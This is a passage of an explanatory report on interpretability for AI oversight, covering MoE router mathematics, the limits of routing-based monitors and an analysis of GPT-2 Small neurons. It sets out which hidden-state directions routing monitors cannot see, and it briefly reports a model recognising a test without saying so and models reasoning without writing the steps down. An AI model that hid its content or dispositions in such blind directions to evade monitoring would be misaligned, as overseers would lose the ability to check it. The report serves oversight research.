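# Can oversight read a neural network's control logic without reading its knowledge?

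## What counts as control and what counts as knowledge in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers record the numbers passing through a network and change some of them to try to work out which parts do what. The field first aimed to explain whole networks, but several studies from 2026 point to a narrower goal. They report that a person can read the parts of a network that determine which other parts run on a given piece of text, while the knowledge in the rest of the network stays spread over thousands of units. If that is right, an overseer such as a developer's safety team or an outside auditor might check how a model directs its own computation without first decoding everything the model knows.

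Reading only the control logic is appealing largely because it can be much smaller than the rest of the network. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Forty-eight small components called routers choose which of its subnetworks run. The routers have about 12.6 million parameters in total, roughly one in 2,400 of the model's parameters, based on the dimensions listed in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026). In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, the share is closer to one in 4,500.

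Reading the rest of a network has proved hard enough that two large laboratories no longer make it their main goal. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic and says the work is urgent because developers catch problems partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. A small internal part that people could read reliably would therefore help overseers a lot, though much less if the problems they fear never showed up in it.

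### How a transformer processes one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This vector, called the hidden state, passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

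Attention moves information between tokens. Several attention heads work side by side in each layer, and for the token at position *i* a single head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

to the stream. Here $h_j$ is the hidden state of the token at position *j*, $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from *i* to *j*, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ are matrices that training has fixed. The shares come from a different pair of matrices, which score how well two tokens match. So the two halves of the job come apart, as Elhage and colleagues point out: $A$ settles where the head draws information from, and $W_O W_V$ settles what it carries over. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The attention pattern leads from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally",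 and the output matrices copy "Sally" across as a candidate for the next word. Someone who saw only the pattern would know which word the head drew on, and would have to guess what it took.

The MLP processes each token separately, using 3,072 neurons per layer in GPT-2 Small. Each neuron compares the hidden state with a pattern in its input weights, and an activation function turns the result into a number that is close to zero for a poor match and large for a good one. The neuron then adds its output vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. The activation therefore determines both whether the neuron contributes and how much. GPT-2's smooth activation function seldom gives exactly zero, so describing a neuron as "firing" requires choosing a threshold. Many newer models, including Qwen3, compute two numbers per neuron from the same input, a gate and a value, and multiply them.

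Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models put a coarser choice on top of this. Their designers replace a layer's single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and add a router, a matrix $R$ with one row for each expert. The router scores the experts, the *k* experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the stream:

$$r = Rh, \qquad T = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest } r_e, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{e \in T} g_e\, E_e(h)$$

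$E_e(h)$ is what expert *e* computes from the hidden state, and $g_e$ is its weight, which the model derives from the score $r_e$. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, and *k* is 2. Only the first and third experts run. Softmax, the usual way to turn scores into weights, is applied to their two scores and gives the first a weight of about 0.73 and the third about 0.27. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. A token's expert path is the sequence of experts that process it from layer to layer.

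Each expert still contains neurons, usually with their own gates, so a log of expert choices omits much of the switching. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, encountered this problem because it separates the effect of gates from the effect of values by comparing paired inputs. In an MoE layer, the two inputs in a pair may go to different experts with unrelated gates, and the comparison then no longer makes sense for the layer as a whole.

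Control signals determine which computation runs next. They include attention shares, gate values, router scores, and neuron activations insofar as they act as switches. Content is what the chosen computation works on and passes along. Networks don't separate the two cleanly. Ye and colleagues describe the residual stream as both state and instruction, because the same vector carries information and determines what happens to it. The overlap goes further in an ordinary (dense) MLP, where a single activation is both the switch and the quantity the neuron writes.

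### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in use

A language model's stored knowledge is in its weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt. A model that can name the capital of France still stores that fact when the prompt is about sourdough, though its hidden states may then contain no trace of Paris. When the prompt is about France, some of the stored knowledge becomes active as a pattern in the hidden states, and tools that read those states may be able to detect it.

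The best of these tools are now quite good. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model identified its situation as a test but did not write this in its output. But each description covers only what one input has activated. Running the tool on prompts about sourdough would not show what the model could recall about explosives. Any monitor of control signals has the same limit, because those signals also exist only while the model is processing an input. Monitoring activity bears directly only on whether a model is using a piece of dangerous knowledge, which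 is a separate question from whether the model has it.

### Units, and the tools for reading them

The usual explanation for why content is hard to read is superposition. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can give each of its features (meaningful properties of the input, such as "this is French") one of these nearly perpendicular directions. The features then interfere slightly, which rarely does harm if few are active at once. This lets features outnumber neurons, so they have to share them. A neuron that responds to many unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the two are distinct, because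 a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons.

Much of the field accepted this account for years, but in late 2026 it is under dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job, with 2 to 4 percent not yet understood. The results for MoE models are roughly similar. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and notes that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position and expects this sort of compression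 in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured a different quantity in 23 open models, the number of neurons that must stay on for each token to keep the model's error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. Both results can be true. If Cammarata is right, a person can name most individual neurons, and the idea that content is unreadable in principle looks much weaker. But someone reading one prediction by a large model would still have to combine thousands of names, so a few control parts remain attractive, if only because they would take less work to read.

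Three tools appear throughout this literature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that rewrites a vector of activity as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned directions. Its users hope that each entry will be monosemantic, meaning that it represents a single concept. Cammarata objects that they end up studying the second network instead of the first. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property, such as the language of the text. Sawant and Krejčí caution that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not how the model uses it. In ablation, researchers test use directly by zeroing or removing a component and seeing what changes. A large change is good evidence that the component mattered on those inputs, but a small change is harder to interpret because another part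 of the network may perform the same function.

Researchers often combine the tools. *RouterInterp* (2026), for example, estimates how much removing each SAE feature would change a router's choice of a given expert. It then has a language model write a plain description of the expert from texts in which the leading features and the expert are both active.

### Three things "interpretable" can mean

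When researchers call part of a network interpretable, they may mean that the part's state predicts something of interest, that a person can understand what the part responds to, or that the part causes the behaviour being studied. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A small experiment by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), shows the gap. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, and two of its features became active on the same token. Texts about green activated both features most strongly, and both made green-related output words more likely, so a person would have labelled each one "green". The researchers then suppressed each in turn. The model still answered "Green" without the first feature, but answered "Red" without the second. The first feature fed into features for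 hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked for green's hex value.

Anthropic then tested whether this was an isolated case. It assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group able to change the model's output, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would average 0.5. With the standard descriptions, the ranking scored 0.446, barely better than chance. Information about which later features each candidate feeds into improved the score to 0.355. The groups were deliberately hard, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, but a good label clearly doesn't establish that a feature causes the output.

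A component can also have a known causal role without being interpretable. A router's row for one expert is a list of a few thousand numbers. Together with the hidden state, these numbers determine the expert's score exactly, so they certainly affect whether it is selected, but nobody can tell what the expert is for by looking at them. Similarly, a classifier trained on router scores might flag dangerous requests with high accuracy without its builders knowing why it works.

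The standard needed depends on the job. An alarm can rely on prediction alone while the correlation lasts, but further training or a determined attacker may end it. Correcting a model by adjusting its control signals requires causation. Understanding lets a person judge whether the alarm or the correction will still work in a situation nobody has tested. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may need any of the three and must state which one its evidence meets.

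### A distinction borrowed from software

The distinction between control and knowledge comes from programming, where a program holds the logic, a database holds the facts, and an engineer can replace one without changing the other. This report's question takes its form from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), which describes the last MLP of GPT-2 Small as a readable program of 27 neurons wrapped around an opaque database of about 3,040 neurons.

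The division between control and knowledge in neural networks is a hypothesis, since nobody designs it into them. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the model's predictions, and nothing in that procedure rewards keeping facts out of the control logic. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) likens a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's working memory. This analogy suggests there is no such division, because a fact about Paris would be part of the program rather than an entry in a separate database. Reading the program without reading the facts would then mean skipping most of the code.

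The hypothesis is most likely to hold in MoE models, because their designers built in a component whose only job is to choose which experts to use. Ye and colleagues suspect that dense models have a similar division, but these models make no discrete choice that would reveal it. Even a perfect separation would solve only part of an overseer's problem, because a model might send a recipe for bread and a recipe for a nerve agent through the same experts in the same order, and the two would differ only in content.

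## What the mathematics of gates and routers allows a monitor to see

A router in an MoE model computes its scores with one matrix multiplication. Anyone who has the matrix can therefore work out exactly which differences between hidden states can affect the choice of experts at that layer, without training a probe or running an experiment. Linear algebra can thus partly answer whether a bread recipe and a nerve-agent recipe could take the same route through the model.

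### Splitting the hidden state in two

Each of the router's scores in $r = Rh$ is the dot product of the hidden state $h$ with one row of $R$. A vector $b$ at right angles to every row has a dot product of zero with all of them, so $Rb = 0$. Vectors like this make up the null space of $R$, while all the combinations of the rows make up its row space. Every hidden state splits in exactly one way into a part from each. To compute the parts, Ye and colleagues factorise $R$ by singular value decomposition, a standard method that yields perpendicular unit vectors spanning the row space. With those vectors as the columns of $V$,

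$$h_{\text{vis}} = VV^{\top}h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - h_{\text{vis}}, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0.$$

The component of the hidden state $h$ in the null space of the router matrix $R$ is router-blind, and the remaining component is router-visible. Adding any null-space vector $b$ to the hidden state gives $R(h+b) = Rh + Rb = Rh$, so the scores, the selected experts and their weights all stay the same. But the experts receive $h + b$, so their output may change completely.

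Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and a router picks one of two experts to run. The router's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so its scores are the first two numbers. The hidden states $h = (2, 1, 5)$ and $h' = (2, 1, -5)$ both give scores of 2 and 1, so the first expert runs each time. If that expert pushes the output towards "yes" when the third number is positive and towards "no" when it is negative, the model gives opposite answers. A routing-only monitor, which sees only router scores or expert choices, records the same thing both times. This router is much like the one in *Self-Routing* (2026), which drops the router matrix and uses selected coordinates of the hidden state as the scores. Ordinary routers use combinations of coordinates, so finding the directions they ignore requires the factorisation.

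The choice of experts depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights, so $(7, 6, 5)$ would also go to the first expert in the toy model. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove this redundancy by subtracting the average row from every row of $R$. With $E$ experts, at most $E - 1$ directions can then affect the choice. The four models they examined use all $E - 1$ directions (31 for 32 experts, 63 for 64, and so on), and the expert choices computed from those directions alone matched the originals exactly.

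Normalisation complicates this split. In most current models, including those in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the router receives a rescaled copy of the residual stream. The model makes this copy by dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor. The split is exact for the copy, but a larger blind part in the original stream increases the divisor and shrinks all the scores by the same proportion. A router without added bias terms still picks the same experts, but their weights move closer together. If both toy experts ran, increasing the third number from 5 to 50 would lower the first expert's weight from about 0.58 to 0.51. Logged weights would therefore reveal a little about the blind part's size but nothing about its sign, because 5 and −5 produce the same divisor.

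### How much of the model a router can respond to

Each router in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 rows, one per expert, so its row space has at most 128 dimensions. At any one layer, at least 1,920 of the model's 2,048 dimensions therefore cannot affect which experts run. The model's 48 routers have 128 × 2,048 weights each, or about 12.6 million in total. Since every router runs on every token, these weights make up about one in 260 of the 3.3 billion parameters that *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) counts as in use for each token.

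A log of expert choices is narrower still. There are about 1.43 trillion ways to pick 8 experts from 128, and telling that many possibilities apart takes

$$\log_2\binom{128}{8} \approx 40.4 \text{ bits}$$

per layer, or about 1,940 bits per token over 48 layers. For comparison, the hidden state at a single layer has 2,048 numbers, which occupy 32,768 bits at the usual 16-bit precision. The same arithmetic for three other models uses the dimensions in Ye and colleagues' survey and in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), which describes a newer Qwen model:

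| Model | MoE layers | Experts run per layer | Hidden width | Most a router can read | Bits per layer | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 8 of 128 | 2,048 | 6.3% | 40 | 1,940 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 8 of 256 | 2,048 | 12.5% | 49 | 1,940 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 45 | 8 of 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% | 40 | 1,820 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 24 | 4 of 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% | 15 | 360 |

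The newer Qwen model and GLM-4.5-Air also have a shared expert that runs on every token. No router chooses it, so it never appears in a log of routing choices.

These bit counts are upper limits, and real logs carry much less information because models use some combinations of experts far more than others. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) measures how often each combination occurs in gpt-oss-20b and lowers the limit from 363 bits per token to 206. Identifying a token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18. Nuriyev and Kulp also trained a decoder on logs from 100 million tokens, and it recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in new 32-token passages from the expert choices alone. This is a serious privacy problem, and it shows that what is "router-blind" can still be present in the log. Recovering the text is less useful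 for oversight, because a developer monitoring its own model normally has the text already. The overseer wants to know what the model is doing with the text, and a log could reveal every word of a prompt without showing that.

### Why the guarantee covers only one layer

The guarantee that blind content leaves the scores unchanged applies to only one router. The next layer's router has a different matrix with a different row space, and between the two routers, attention and the experts both act on the full hidden state. Suppose the toy model has a second layer whose router reads the second and third numbers. Even if the first layer adds nothing to the stream, the second router's scores are 1 and 5 for $h$ but 1 and −5 for $h'$, so the two tokens go to different experts. Blind content can also reach a later router indirectly, when an expert converts it into a direction that router reads or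 when attention copies it to another token. Ye and colleagues find that this happens constantly in real models, where the blind part at one layer predicts the next layer's leading expert better than the visible part does.

If a model's routers have fewer rows in total than the model has dimensions, some directions are hidden from all of them. The 48 routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B have 128 rows each, or 6,144 in total. That is three times the model's number of dimensions, so together they could read every direction. The 24 routers in gpt-oss-20b have only 768 rows in total, so at least 2,112 of that model's 2,880 dimensions are hidden from all of them. Information stored there can change an expert choice only if another component transforms it or if its size affects the router's input through normalisation. The router matrices alone don't show how often that happens.

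If content becomes relevant only in the last layer, no later router can respond to it. When the model is generating text, its "yes" or "no" becomes the next input token, and the routers can then respond to the difference. But by then the answer is already in the output, where a text monitor would also have found it.

Splitting the hidden state is not enough to audit some newer designs. The router in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) adds a second term to its scores, computed from a routing state that the model carries from layer to layer. Two tokens with identical hidden states could therefore go to different experts, so an auditor would have to record the carried state as well.

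### What similar and different scores imply

A monitor compares new records with old ones, so it matters what a match between two records says about the hidden states behind them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a bound on this. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions in which a model's hidden states vary most. For any two hidden states,

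$$\|Rh - Rh'\| \;\le\; \|R\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h - h')\| \;+\; \|R(I-\Pi)(h - h')\|.$$

The proof splits $h - h'$ into the part along those directions and the remainder, then applies the triangle inequality. The last term is small when most of the variation lies along the chosen directions. The first term is the distance between the two states times the largest factor by which $R$ can stretch it, so similar hidden states must have similar scores. The converse is false because, in the toy model, $h$ and $h'$ are 10 units apart but have identical scores.

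Wang and colleagues tested the bound on all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts, at the middle layer of five models. When they plotted the distance between hidden states against the distance between scores, the points formed a triangle. Close states always had close scores, but distant states could have either close or distant scores. They conclude that understanding what experts specialise in is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of hidden states, and possibly harder. A monitor can treat unusual scores as evidence of an unusual state, because very different scores must come from different states. Familiar scores are much weaker evidence that the state is familiar, since a state unlike anything in the monitor's training data can also produce them.

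Similar states can activate different experts because the cut-off at the top $k$ scores is sharp, so Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they say that similar states must activate similar experts. Changing the two toy experts' scores from 1.51 and 1.49 to 1.49 and 1.51 switches the selection from the first expert to the second. According to Labzin and colleagues, the selection is guaranteed to stay the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out. Expert choices are therefore a noisier record than scores, since a tiny change can flip a choice near a tie and a fairly large change can leave the choice unaltered when the gap is wide.

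Training also affects which directions are blind. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that rewards spreading tokens evenly over the experts, because otherwise the router would send most tokens to a few of them. For a simplified version of this objective, and assuming small scores, Wang and colleagues prove that the best router gives all experts the same score for any component that every hidden state shares, so the component doesn't affect which experts are chosen. They see signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, but none in a model whose developers balanced the load by another method. Load balancing is only one part of training, so real routers should show the effect partially. But if a persistent disposition of a model added the same component to nearly every token's hidden state, the balancing term would tend to remove that component's influence on routing.

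### Dense layers have no blind directions

The blind spot comes from having fewer experts than dimensions. An ordinary MLP layer has more neurons than dimensions. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 3,072 neurons per layer for 768 dimensions. Unless the neurons' input weights happen not to span all 768 dimensions, any change to the hidden state alters the input to at least one neuron. Taken together, the experts in an MoE model have the same property. By Ye and colleagues' figures, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, so the eight that run have 6,144 gates for 2,048 dimensions.

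A monitor that logs the exact input to all 3,072 activation functions in a GPT-2 Small layer has 3,072 linear equations in 768 unknowns and can solve them for the hidden state. The log therefore holds the same content in different coordinates, and it is no easier to read than the hidden state.

Recording only whether each neuron is on or off shrinks the log to 3,072 bits per layer but discards magnitudes. For example, the on/off state of a neuron that fires when the third number is positive would separate $(2, 1, 5)$ from $(2, 1, -5)$, but not from $(2, 1, 50)$. In gated MLPs, the record also loses the sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots the two factors of a sample neuron in Google's Gemma 3 4B and finds that, when the gate is on, the other factor is positive about as often as it is negative. The neuron therefore adds its output vector about as often as it subtracts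 it, and an on/off record doesn't show which. How much these losses matter depends on the purpose. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) finds that the on/off states of eight neurons can predict whether a token needs much nonlinear processing, while magnitudes add information about how much it needs.

### One pattern of gates, one linear map

Networks built with the ReLU activation function show precisely what an on/off record contains. ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once it is settled which neurons are on, nothing nonlinear remains, and a layer computes

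$$W_{\text{out}}\, D\, (W_{\text{in}} h + c) + d,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and $c$ and $d$ are fixed vectors. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. A network of two neurons that computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ has two main patterns. With the first neuron on it returns $x$, and with the second on it returns $-x$. The pattern says which map the network applies, but the inputs 3 and 300 share a pattern and still give different outputs.

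Stacking layers preserves this structure. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) restates the standard result that a deep ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, flat-sided regions in which every input produces the same on/off pattern and goes through the same affine map. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes these regions as the basic units of interpretability. It gives each region a binary code with one digit per neuron, which also labels the pathway that the input takes. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody could list the codes for a large model. The paper also shows that the magnitude of activations at one layer can affect which neurons switch on in later layers. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations that an image of a cougar produced in a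 classifier, without changing their direction, the pattern in later layers changed and the network classified the animal as a cheetah.

Current language models use smooth activation functions, normalisation and attention, so they don't divide their inputs into exact regions. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gets a similar result for one input at a time. Golden runs a model on a prompt, then holds the gate values, normalisation divisors and attention shares from that run fixed. This leaves a linear map from the prompt's token vectors to the output. This map reproduces the real output with a relative error of about one in a million in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each new prompt requires calculating a new map.

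Golden's result undermines a neat division between control and knowledge. A word's token vector is the same in every prompt, so everything else the model contributes must be in the map, which the control signals select. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden broke the map into its main components and translated them into words. Many related to bridges and the local geography, especially the Golden Gate Bridge. Those associations come from the model's stored knowledge, and the gate and attention values had selected them.

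### Do the gates hold what a network has learned?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, had argued several years earlier that gates hold almost everything a ReLU network learns. They write the output as a sum over paths, where a path runs from one input through one neuron in each layer to the output:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{p} x_p \, A_p(x)\, v_p.$$

Here $x_p$ is the input at the start of path $p$, $v_p$ is the product of the weights along it, and $A_p(x)$ is 1 if every gate on the path is on and 0 otherwise. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons has 18 paths. The formula separates the gates from the weights they act on, which makes it possible to train one without the other.

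For their main test, Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, and froze a copy of it to supply the gates. They then gave a second network those gates and random weights, and trained only the weights. The second network reached 79.7 percent accuracy, against 80.3 percent for the original. With gates from an untrained network, the same procedure reached 67.1 percent. With gates copied after 10 of the 60 rounds of training, it reached 72 percent, and accuracy rose steadily with later copies.

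The experiment shows that learned gates account for nearly all of the gain in accuracy over random ones, which is a weaker claim than "almost all information is in the gates". Random gates with trained weights already account for most of the accuracy above the 10 percent that guessing would score. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) had drawn the opposite lesson from similar results, arguing that training matters mainly for the linear weights and that random gates are expressive enough. The second network in the 2020 experiment also learned its weights from the labelled photographs, so the gates did not have to supply the categories by themselves. A follow-up, *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021), feeds the second network a constant in place of the image, so everything that network receives about the picture comes through the gates.

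All of this work used small image classifiers, and the findings may not hold for facts in a language model. If they do, a monitor that reads every gate is already reading knowledge. Control logic is then a small, separate target for oversight only where a few components control many others, as routers do.

A complete gate record would also be hard to read. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies small networks that compute logical formulas. Such a network can detect that two inputs are both true by assigning the pair a code, which is a set of neurons such as 4 and 10. Each of those neurons computes $\text{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 - 1)$, which is positive only when both inputs are 1. Other pairs' codes share some of the same neurons, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated formulas. All of the logic is in the switching, but a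 neuron's state means little until someone has worked out the codes. Adler and colleagues did this from the weights alone, mostly for networks with a single hidden layer.

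## A close reading of one layer of GPT-2 Small

A dense model has no router, so anyone who wants to read its control logic separately has to find it among ordinary neurons. Peter Balogh tried this in 2026 on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which makes the final adjustment before the model scores the possible next tokens. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (March) identifies eight neurons that track how much work the layer does on a token. *Darkness Visible* (April) extends the eight to the readable program of 27 neurons and classifies the other 3,040 or so as unreadable. The two papers name every neuron in the program and publish enough numbers for readers to test the claim.

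### Finding the neurons

For the March paper, Balogh ran 500,000 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the model and computed the layer's best linear approximation. The distance between this approximation and the layer's real output measures how much nonlinear processing a token received. Balogh then compared the 25 percent of tokens with the least nonlinear processing to the 5 percent with the most, counting a neuron as on if its activation exceeded 0.1.

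Neuron 2,123 (N2123) was on for 0.4 percent of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7 percent of the highly nonlinear ones. Seven other neurons were each on for at least 74 percent of the nearly linear tokens but no more than about 26 percent of the highly nonlinear ones. Balogh calls these seven "consensus neurons" and N2123 the "exception handler", a programmer's term for code that takes over when the normal procedure fails.

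The number of consensus neurons that are on predicts N2123's state closely. It also predicts how much the model needs the layer, which Balogh measured by zeroing the layer's whole output and recording the change in perplexity. Perplexity is a standard measure of prediction error, and a model with a perplexity of 32 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 32 tokens. These are the March results:

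| Consensus neurons on | Share of tokens | N2123 on | Rise in perplexity without the layer | Effect of the layer on the correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% | × 1.15 |
| 1 of 7 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 32.6% | × 1.08 |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% | × 1.05 |
| 3 of 7 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% | × 1.03 |
| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% | × 0.97 |
| 5 of 7 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% | × 0.94 |
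| 6 of 7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% | × 0.90 |
| 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | × 0.85 |

Balogh checked that the pattern was not an accident of firing rates. In each of 1,000 trials, Balogh drew seven random neurons that were usually on and one that was usually off. N2123's firing rate varies by 94 percentage points across the levels of consensus, while the largest variation in any random set was 53.5 points. In an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small, N2123 was on for about 78 percent of tokens regardless of the level of consensus, so the pattern comes from training. The random trials are an easier test than they look, though, because Balogh had picked the real eight out of 3,072 neurons for their extreme shifts but did not search for the best random set in the same way.

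*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* describes the opposition between N2123 and the consensus neurons as "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights". The counts suggest a weaker opposition, since N2123 and the consensus neuron N2 were both on for 18,259 tokens, about a third of the tokens that activated N2123. Balogh reports that the pair is 95.7 percent exclusive, but this figure comes from dividing the overlap by all tokens that activated either neuron, most of which activated only N2. On the same measure, 220 of the 1,000 random sets beat the real neurons' average.

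Balogh's predictions from the on/off states of another eight neurons were also only modestly accurate. They were right 79.2 percent of the time about whether a token was in the quarter processed most nonlinearly, while always answering "no" would be right about 75 percent of the time.

### The program

For the April paper, Balogh used 512,000 tokens from the same collection and added 19 neurons to N2123. The resulting 20 exception neurons form three tiers, according to how often each is on when N2123 is strongly active. Balogh then zeroed each tier to see what it contributed:

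| Tier | Neurons | What they do, according to Balogh | Share of the output's size on exception tokens | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5, including N2123 | Push the output towards "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Lower the scores of wrong candidates and repair split words | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
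| All exception neurons | 20 | | | +2.1% |

In pseudocode, the program counts the consensus neurons, checks whether N2123 is firing and, if so, runs the three tiers. The remaining neurons then strengthen or weaken what attention has already added to the residual stream. Balogh compares this design to software in which "the control flow is open-source but the database is encrypted".

In one of Balogh's examples, the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", "moon" is the leading candidate before the layer acts. Adding the Core's output puts "the" in the lead, adding the Differentiators' output lowers the scores of wrong words, and adding the remaining neurons' output puts "moon" back in the lead. Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. The order of the steps comes from the order in which Balogh added the contributions, because the real layer adds all 3,072 at once.

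The "if" in the pseudocode is similarly loose. Every neuron runs on every token, and most of the exception neurons fire about as often as usual when N2123 is strongly active. Only six of the 20 fire clearly more often on those tokens, at 1.07 to 1.41 times their normal rates, and N2123 itself has the highest increase.

Balogh also calls the Core a single fused unit because its neurons fire together. In the closest pair, both neurons fire on 99.8 percent of the tokens where at least one does. Balogh compares this with the 90 percent expected from two unrelated neurons that each fire 95 percent of the time. But the Core neurons fire on between 90 and 100 percent of exception tokens, and two unrelated neurons that each fire 99.9 percent of the time would also reach 99.8 percent. Much of the apparent coordination may just mean that these neurons fire nearly all the time.

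### Does the program control anything?

Zeroing N2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1 percent at every level of consensus, and forcing it on when all seven consensus neurons agree has no measurable effect either. Balogh accepts the implication and compares N2123 to a display that shows a vote count: "Removing the counter does not change the election." The pseudocode includes a comment to the same effect.

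Removing all 20 exception neurons raises perplexity by 2.1 percent, while removing the whole layer raises it by 16.9 percent in the March data. Most of the layer's contribution therefore seems to come from neurons that Balogh did not read. Neither paper reports the effect of removing the seven consensus neurons, which would be the most direct test of whether their agreement controls anything.

N2123 thus predicts how much the layer will do to a token but does not control that processing. An overseer could use it for prediction, but could not correct the model by changing it. A normal activation also wouldn't guarantee normal processing, because the processing doesn't depend on N2123.

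### Tests for stored facts

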